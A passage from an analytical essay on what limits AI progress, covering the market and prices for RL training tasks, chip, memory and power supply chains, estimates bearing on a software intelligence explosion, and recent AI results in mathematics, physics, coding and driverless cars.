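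A grader can also fail good work. Mechanize gives the example of a model told to push its finished code to the main branch, the official version of the project. The model copied the project and pushed the code to the copy's main branch. The grader checked the original, found no change and scored the work zero. The developer would learn nothing about the model's programming from that score.

Finally, the supplier adjusts the difficulty. RL needs at least one success among a group of attempts, and several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. If the success rate is p and the model makes n attempts, then

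chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 73 per cent in 64 attempts and 92 per cent in 128. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second expert tries it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

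Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and developers need harder ones to replace them. The simulated software stays useful for longer. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models. The accountant could set many more problems in the same law firm.

Mechanize spends a week on each task, mostly checking and repairing the grader. Its engineers write little code themselves and mainly direct AI agents, which build features, write tests and analyse other agents' attempts.

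### What the tasks cost

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews with people at environment startups, newer AI companies and the leading developers. They interviewed nine people on calls and another nine in writing, and four more people checked the findings. The prices date from early 2026 at the latest, and Barber and Denain expected the market to change a lot within a year.

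| Purchase | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| An especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A good copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two founders |

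Dzieza and Field report that about five companies do most of the buying. A supplier that sells to only one of them gives up perhaps three or four other sales, so charging four or five times as much for exclusivity roughly makes up for the loss. If developers believed that one environment could put them far ahead of their rivals, we might expect them to pay much more than that. This is a rough inference from two people's recollections, but it doesn't support the idea that a developer can gain a lasting lead by buying exclusive environments.

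The interviewees disagreed with the common view that experts are scarce. One founder said, "Finding the experts isn't that hard", and named quality control as the main bottleneck. Managers have to keep contractors motivated, stop them from secretly using a language model to write the tasks, and confirm that someone checked the answers. Mercor's figures fit this account, since the company advertises a network of five million experts but only about 30,000 work on its platform each week, according to an article excerpted by beSpacific.

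People in the industry say developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run. If each takes ten hours to write, 100,000 rubrics take a million hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $100 million, about 0.5 per cent of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The 30,000 people who work for Mercor each week could write them in under a month if each gave ten hours a week. Checking the rubrics is harder to speed up, because new managers first have to learn what a good one looks like.

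Mechanize argues that developers should spend far more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing power a developer would use to train on one. They assumed that a model would soon produce 500,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in each attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and make 64 attempts:

500,000 × $15/1,000,000 × 64 = $480

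If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total. Spending that much on computing and only $100 on the task would be wasteful, they argue.

The $2,400 was a projection for the following year. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would bring the total for all five runs to $480. The $15 price was what customers paid to use the model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues chose it because a developer could sell the same computing power to customers, but running the chips may cost the developer much less. At $1 per attempt, the total would be $320. The argument that data and computing power complement each other still holds with these lower figures, but the amount a developer should spend on each task could be several times smaller.

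They also predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. About five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still mostly reported lower prices. Mechanize needs high prices more than most suppliers do. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer* offers $375,000 a year, so a task that takes one engineer a week costs about $7,200 in salary alone. To cover that, Mechanize has to charge well above the usual range or sell the same task several times.

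Two people in the wider dispute have a stake in Mechanize. Erdil, who debated the intelligence explosion with Kokotajlo, co-wrote the essay. Mechanize lists Dwarkesh Patel as an investor, though he has argued that such tasks are either pointless or a sign that human-level AI isn't near.

Estimates of total spending are less reliable than prices. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million tasks, and training on them would take $2.4 billion of computing power by Mechanize's estimate. That computing is about an eighth of OpenAI's projected research computing, so computing still makes up most of the budget. *Feeding the machine* reports industry guesses that total spending on training data exceeded $10 billion in 2025. That seems high compared with suppliers' revenue. Surge took in over $1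 billion in 2024, Scale expected $2 billion in 2025, and Mercor earned less than $614 million that year. These figures add up to about $3.6 billion, so developers' own teams and dozens of smaller suppliers would have to account for the rest.

### Practice material that models make

The cheapest tasks come from automated production, which works best in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks that a largely automatic process extracted from GitHub. The process started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to their projects. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the process kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's change and every such test passed afterwards. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Buying that many would cost between $4 million and $43 million at the prices Barber and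 Denain report. Mechanize's staff of about 35 would need about twelve years to produce them if each person made one task a week.

Another method, SWE-smith, has a model introduce errors into a working program and keeps those that make a test fail. The solution is already known because the original program worked. This doesn't require a human to have made the mistake first, though people still wrote the original programs and their tests.

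Automation has also begun to work outside programming. Chen, Faria and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, in *DR Tulu 2*, had an AI agent write research questions and graders from collections of documents. They also built a local imitation of web search, which cut the search costs for training from $4,548 to $17.52. A small model trained this way improved from 27.5 to 38.2 per cent accuracy on the live web, at least as much as a model trained with live search.

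This result counts against the broad claim that simulations are too simple to be useful. But those documents already contained the information, and anybody can check an answer against them. A petroleum engineer's unrecorded judgement about a well isn't in any document the agent could read.

Legal memos and consulting reports are harder to grade because no test can confirm that they are good. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on artificially generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, each with its own scoring. Across six sets of office tasks, the model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than the open model it started from. On the company's own tasks, it beat Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Claude Fable 5. However, the gain from training was modest, and the starting model had already learned a great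 deal from earlier training.

Some suppliers are also automating their own work. Handshake has built an automatic grader called Gandalf. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. The comparison leaves out contractors, who probably cost far more than employees, but it suggests that better models already help Mercor produce its data.

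How far models can replace experts in writing practice tasks depends on how much expert checking the tasks need. A model can produce a thousand accounting tasks in an afternoon, but if 5 per cent of the answers are wrong and nobody knows which, an accountant still has to check all of them. In January 2026 people still wrote most rubrics, and Kourabi and Patel found that developers preferred data from humans.

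### What high spending can show

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, expects high-quality human data in each field to become the main bottleneck for AI. In *Feeding the machine*, he points out that developers are spending more on data than ever, even though the need for it should fall as AI becomes more general. Foody similarly says that RL has "a limited generalization radius", so developers need new tests and criteria for everything they want to improve.

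Rising spending can't establish this by itself. Suppose developers triple what they spend on tasks:

| | Tasks bought | Price per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| After, if nobody can make more tasks | 1 million | $3,000 | $3 billion |
| After, if suppliers can easily expand | 3 million | $1,000 | $3 billion |

Newspapers would report the same increase in spending on practice tasks whether or not suppliers could produce more of them. If supply is fixed, the extra money buys no extra practice, and the shortage holds back training. If suppliers can expand, developers get as much practice as they are willing to pay for. They will shift money between tasks and chips until another dollar does about as much good on either, so tasks won't be a bottleneck.

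The available evidence suggests that the supply of expert knowledge and practice tasks is limited, but not rigidly. Handshake's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company couldn't meet demand, and one founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks limited his firm's revenue. Unmet demand at the going price means that something is in short supply. But new suppliers have appeared quickly, and a business that grew from $150 million to $1 billion in nine months can't have faced a very rigid limit.

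Mercor's accounts also suggest that experts are not the scarce input. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying contractors and other direct costs, rose from 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 per cent by 2030. If experts were scarce, they could demand a growing share of what developers pay, which would reduce the margin. The rise isn't proof, because Mercor may have started selling more software and less labour, but it is consistent with what we heard from the interviewees who said that experts were easy to find.

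Developers have twice had to manage with less from a major supplier. In one case, in June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, and rival developers left because they no longer trusted Scale to be neutral. Demand for Handshake, another supplier, tripled overnight. Kourabi and Patel still reported major gains from RL over the following months, which suggests that developers could replace even a very large supplier without much delay.

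The other case is less clear. In March 2026 hackers stole data from Mercor, and Meta suspended its work with the company. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Foody nevertheless told Lazarus that every leading developer had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach, and Mercor's revenue doubled. Lazarus wonders whether that reflects loyalty or a lack of other suppliers as large as Mercor. If developers lacked alternatives, the organisation of thousands of experts is harder to replace than the experts themselves.

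Developers are trying to depend less on any one supplier. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms and is often a new firm's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. OpenAI buys from fewer firms but spends more, and is building its own team to replace some of them.

Some of the knowledge that companies keep to themselves is for sale. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes an advertisement for a startup founder or chief technology officer who could authorise access to a large private codebase. Mercor said that a few people had accepted the offer. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed startups just for their code. But a profitable law firm, unlike a failed startup, still has secrets to protect, and it might refuse any price that makes sense to the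 developer.

Investors are betting that demand will last. The data supplier AfterQuery was worth $300 million in April 2026 and a reported $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*. In the same month, Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026) reported another large investment, and Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* described a Chinese supplier with only $30 million in orders. These valuations reflect what investors expect to earn and could be right even if the present shortage is brief.

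willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, makes a stronger case that data matters to the best systems. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of training text, tasks and environments in those fields. If he is right, buying practice material does more than fill gaps in office work. But both companies were able to get the material once they decided to pursue it, so their success shows that data is valuable without showing that it is scarce. He also expects data suppliers to do well only until AI far exceeds human ability, and to be a bad investment after that.

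Mercor expects model developers to provide under a third of its revenue by 2030, down from 91 per cent, as ordinary companies increasingly pay to adapt models to their own work. Foody says that an agent needs to know both how people do a task and how one particular company does it. The second kind is close to the local knowledge Hayek described, and every firm has its own. If Mercor's forecast is right, the market for expertise will increasingly affect how fast AI spreads to individual workplaces and have less effect on how fast the best models improve. The forecast assumes that models won't soon learn on the job without outside teachers.

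## The supply of chips, memory and power

Handshake's business in practice tasks grew almost sevenfold in nine months. The companies that make AI chips can't grow that fast, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Chips are therefore the clearest current example of AI developers depending on specialised suppliers.

Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers. In a chip factory, or fab, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on each wafer, layer by layer. Packaging plants then join the finished processors to stacks of fast memory, and data centres run many thousands of these units.

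| Link | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for advanced chips | ASML | A year or two for 30 per cent more |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Three to five years for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two years or more for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | About a year to double, in 2024 and 2025 |
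| Data centres | Many | Usually two to three years |
| Electricity | Many producers, but three main makers of large gas turbines | Four to eight years for new transmission lines in rich countries |

### The machines and the factories

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines that chipmakers need to print advanced chips (Ehsan 2026, *ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build*). In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could build about 65 standard EUV machines a year. It planned to raise that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027, to about 85, and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, to about 110.

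By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. The expected shortfall depends on customers' forecasts, which can change, and a chipmaker that fears a shortage has a reason to ask for more than it needs. ASML can relieve the shortage a little by upgrading machines that chipmakers already own.

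ASML gets its mirrors from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the supply of mirrors is limiting ASML's output. He estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the supply chain will be able to produce about 100 EUV machines a year by 2030. ASML would pass that number in 2028 if it went ahead with the expansion it is considering, so either his estimate is too low or ASML will struggle to get enough mirrors.

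Dylan Patel's host, Dwarkesh Patel, found it hard to believe that suppliers would expand so slowly when the profits were so large. He roughly estimated that $6 billion of fabs and equipment can produce a gigawatt's worth of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year. After five years, those chips would have earned over $1 trillion. Dylan Patel answered that news of such profits takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain. Suppliers also have good reason to be careful. ASML, for example, has to commit money long before it delivers a machine, and its customers' plans or the trade rules may change in the meantime.

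ASML's most important customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. Nearly all AI companies work with TSMC, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, as the industry site SemiWiki reports. Developing a new manufacturing process brings the total to five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and planned to invest up to $64 billion in 2026.

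In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to this expansion. Three months later it said equipment supply was tight and that it expected the chip shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow in the longer run.

The computing power available for AI still grows much faster than the number of lithography machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this computing power multiplies by about 3.3 every year. It can grow faster because new chips do more work than old ones, lithography machines from earlier years keep running, and fabs can switch from phone chips to AI chips. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, rose from 61 per cent of TSMC's revenue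 in the first quarter of 2026 to 68 per cent in the third. That switch can't continue for long, because moving all of TSMC's remaining business to high-performance computing would give the category a one-time increase of only about half.

### Memory, packaging and electricity

Memory takes up even more wafers than processors do. According to figures Dylan Patel gave in an earlier interview, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips requires about 61,000 wafers of processors and 170,000 of memory. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits beside an AI processor. They also make memory for phones and laptops, so they can divert some production to AI. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply bigger customers. During 2026 Wei repeatedly warned that rising component prices were hurting the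 market for cheaper consumer devices. He didn't name memory, but we would expect this if AI were taking memory from other buyers.

Packaging is another area where TSMC is hard to replace. The largest AI chips combine several processors with memory in one package, and Wei thinks TSMC is the only company mass-producing packages of the largest current size, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). The news site t.media reports that demand for this packaging is growing by about 80 per cent a year and that TSMC is trying to triple its capacity. At that rate, two years of growth would use up all the new capacity.

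Developers have more ways around a shortage of data centres or power. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. But in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days by using a disused factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Other developers have also sought turbines, which have become scarce too. Dylan Patel says some people buy turbines just to resell them, because data centres are waiting for them.

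TSMC sent a team to the United States to check whether its customers would have enough electricity and data centres for the chips they wanted. It concluded that demand exceeded what it could make, even after allowing for these limits and for customers' finances. This suggests that chips are currently scarcer than power, though TSMC was also trying to reassure investors who feared a slump.

### Why money doesn't buy a working fab

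A company with enough money could buy the same machines as TSMC and still be unable to make the same chips. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a small error in any one can ruin it. Engineers learn from long experience which settings to adjust and which faults matter. This is tacit knowledge, like that of Polanyi's bulb-blowers.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona shows how long a new factory can take even a company that already has this knowledge. Construction began in 2021, with production planned for 2024. In 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production eventually started in late 2024, and TSMC soon reported about the same share of working chips as in Taiwan. The Arizona factory took more than three years to match factories that had used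 the same family of processes since 2020. Construction and disputes with local unions took up part of that time, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of it.

TSMC still starts its newest processes in Taiwan because, it says, they need "tight integration with R&D operations" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Intel has dealt with the same problem of moving a process to a new site through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces the original down to details like the length of the pipes. Like the Tukanoans preparing manioc, Intel's engineers follow the whole procedure because they can't be sure which parts are unnecessary.

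Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have begun their own chip-making project, Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant but insists on operating it. That may be because only TSMC's staff could run it well, or because TSMC doesn't want to train a competitor. If Terafab matched TSMC within a couple of years without its help, tacit knowledge would look like a much smaller obstacle than it does now.

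AI might make this knowledge easier to acquire, because fabs record large amounts of data from their machines, unlike glass-blowers. But a wafer takes roughly three months to go through an advanced fab, so an AI that thought a thousand times faster than an engineer would still have to wait for the results of its changes.

### Can software improve quickly without more chips?

A software intelligence explosion wouldn't require more chips, because every improvement in software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

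Forecasters measure this with a number called r, which is roughly how many times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation of this form:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ measures how much effort researchers waste by working in parallel on similar things. Then

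r = λ / (1 − φ)

If twice as efficient software lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). This rate rises as the software improves if φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1 when φ < 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total months |
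|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | about 15 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 |

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year. The number of staff and the amount of computing power also roughly triple, so

r ≈ ln(3) / ln(3) = 1

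That is exactly on the borderline, and the inputs aren't good enough to tell which side of it r falls on. Another estimate, which counts all parts of training, has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. But r is lower if research effort is growing faster than staff numbers, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

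Doubling software efficiency also doesn't yet double research effort, because people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure has been rising.

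### When better methods need bigger training runs

These estimates of r come from years when developers were training each new model with more computing power. Forethought notes that some new methods work better, or only work at all, in larger training runs. If software would have improved only half as fast without larger runs, r would be half as large. An r of 1.5 would become 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought says this could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, halving r would raise the required productivity gain from 15 per cent to about 31 per cent.

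Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that such an effect exists. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better methods reduced the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest ones. On a logarithmic scale, progress was less than half as fast for small models. But small models may be a poor guide to what would happen if developers stopped increasing model size now, because today's models are much larger and the methods discovered so far already work well at that size.

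### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. A fixed supply of chips may not matter much if better thinking can replace experiments. Otherwise, a million AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution from the weak-link model. When σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require φ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely because, if it were, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling and an explosion looks possible.

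One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, σ, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and a company that can easily substitute computing for people should respond by buying much more computing per employee. The study put σ at 2.58, which implies that a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would lead a company to use about 380 times as much per researcher.

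However, the experiments also got bigger. An experiment that would have used most of a company's chips in 2016 would be tiny by the standards of 2024. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate based on the number of experiments close to the size of the best models. These experiments got more expensive, because the models grew faster than computing prices fell. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

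The second estimate is weak because Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing most companies used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They measure the number of large experiments as research computing divided by training computing, so this measure is the same throughout their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

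The ratio of experimental to training computing is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, compared with Whitfill and Wu's one to three. If Whitfill and Wu were wrong by the same factor every year, their estimates of σ wouldn't change, but the estimates could change a lot if the ratio rose or fell over time.

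The first estimate is also shaky. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. Their paper therefore gives little reason to prefer either answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't settle the matter either, because its model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments.

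How much the supply of chips limits progress depends heavily on how well researchers can learn from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single gain like that raises the number of useful experiments once, but an AI that kept getting better at predicting from small tests would keep raising it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were bad at learning from small tests, since they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak ones.

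Developers could measure σ much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Does one supplier limit the whole field?

ASML and TSMC both have more demand than they can meet, but each is a bottleneck for the whole field only if extra output from it alone would speed up research at many developers.

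The case that specialised suppliers limit AI progress is strongest for ASML. Dylan Patel thinks that anyone who could buy an EUV machine for $400 million could resell it for more than $1 billion. If he is right, chipmakers would pay much more for the machines than ASML charges. TSMC also seems to know how much its customers depend on it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company is increasingly open about its bargaining power.

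Thirty extra EUV machines would be of little use without fabs to put them in, memory to go with the processors, and turbines to power the data centres. If all of these are scarce, increasing just one won't help much, and no single supplier is the bottleneck. We could check for a single bottleneck by looking for idle capacity. Finished data centres standing empty for lack of chips would suggest that the bottleneck is TSMC or one of its suppliers, while chips sitting in warehouses would suggest that it is electricity.

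A shortage may affect smaller developers before the leading ones. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30 per cent of the computing power added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid other buyers. Their computing power could therefore keep growing quickly for a while even if the world's supply grew slowly, leaving less for smaller developers.

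Chinese developers get less than a tenth of new computing power, according to the same interview, yet Raschka found that their best open-weight model was only months behind the leading closed ones. This suggests that a severe shortage of chips doesn't set followers back very far. It is weaker evidence of how a shortage would affect the leaders, since followers can copy methods and train on other models' outputs.

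A better test would be a long interruption at one supplier, such as an earthquake that stopped TSMC's fabs for six months. If every leading developer then had to postpone its next model by several months, TSMC would be limiting the whole field. If developers instead kept their research going with chips that had been serving paying customers, the shortage would raise the price of using AI long before it slowed the development of the best systems.

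## Where gains have arrived in actual use

AI has got much further in mathematics than in bookkeeping. A shortage of chips can't explain the gap, because the models that prove theorems run on the same chips as the models that keep books. There are five other possible explanations. Models may lack an ability that bookkeeping requires, or they may lack the records to learn it from. Developers may have no automatic way to check the work, which makes it hard to train models on it. Regulators may not allow AI to do the work, and organisations may be slow to change.

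### Open problems in mathematics

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presented results on open problems from across mathematics, all produced by one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372. It counts 63 per cent of these as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

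Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a day later OpenAI had it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

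Smaller companies can do this too if they have access to a strong enough model. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central problem in quantum computing theory. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that its research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model.

The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial's value varies appreciably from one input to another, some bit must have an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d. PSI's proof gives roughly 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why this matters for computing. If a quantum algorithm consults its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at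 most 2T. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and stop when no remaining bit matters much. For most random inputs, this gives the quantum algorithm's answer after a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of T. So on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, quantum computers can't be exponentially better.

Researchers had built whole careers around this conjecture, and four of them have already written an exposition of the machine's proof. Aaronson, who proposed the problem with Andris Ambainis, said he was no longer an expert on it. By 25 November he was describing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as already feeling like last week's news (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

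Automatic checking probably explains much of this speed. A developer can have a model attempt many proofs and know for certain which ones worked. Mathematics also has plentiful written records, but they have the same gap that Reed sees in contracts and ledgers. Journals print finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying one idea before another. Models became very good at mathematics anyway, which suggests that a reliable check can make up for incomplete records.

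The check has limits, though. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and even then somebody has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others. The results also answer questions that people had already asked. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview published in September, Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said models still lacked intuition and the ability to build theories and find the right questions, none of which a proof checker can score. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

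### Physics calculations, and what comes before them

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes, with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day, but no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at a total cost of $116. Several of its correct answers at first seemed wrong, until the physicists found errors in their own solutions.

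The problem it failed, which no other model solved either, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27.

Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. One problem was to redo a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. Weaker models simply used the five-dimensional formulas.

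At the time, AI agents hadn't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves. Chandra and colleagues think this is because calculations with definite answers come late in research. Someone first has to construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier problem when the first proves too hard, and the new problems agents suggest focus on details that physicists find dull. On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force inside atomic nuclei, but people had posed that question long before.

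AI's poor taste in research problems could be the result of missing records and slow checking. Physicists rarely write down why they dropped a project, and they may not learn for years whether a question was a good one.

### Software at the companies that make it

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code the company added in September. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

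The second figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it calls for some caution. But the gap between the two figures is plausible, because engineers now spend much of their time deciding what to build and reviewing the result, so a 45-fold increase in code doesn't mean an equal increase in progress.

Models do well on other people's software too. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, at an average cost of about $1.20 and a median time of under six minutes.

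Software has plentiful public code and automatic tests, and nobody needs a licence to write it. At Anthropic, the people adopting the tool also make it. Software is therefore the best example of what AI can do under good conditions, but because these conditions occur together, it is hard to tell which matters most.

### Driverless cars and roadworks

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company reports that, across 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

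On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of a California freeway that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company could show that they handle roadworks and emergency vehicles safely.

Regulation was the immediate cause of the pause in freeway rides, but the cars' inability to handle construction zones reliably seems to matter at least as much. Regulators had imposed a similar restriction in May, and Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Its cars then entered construction zones again. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

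The good safety record is compatible with that. Suppose construction closures account for 1 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Suppose also that a driverless car has 80 per cent fewer crashes everywhere else but ten times as many at closures. Its total compared with human drivers would be

0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.30

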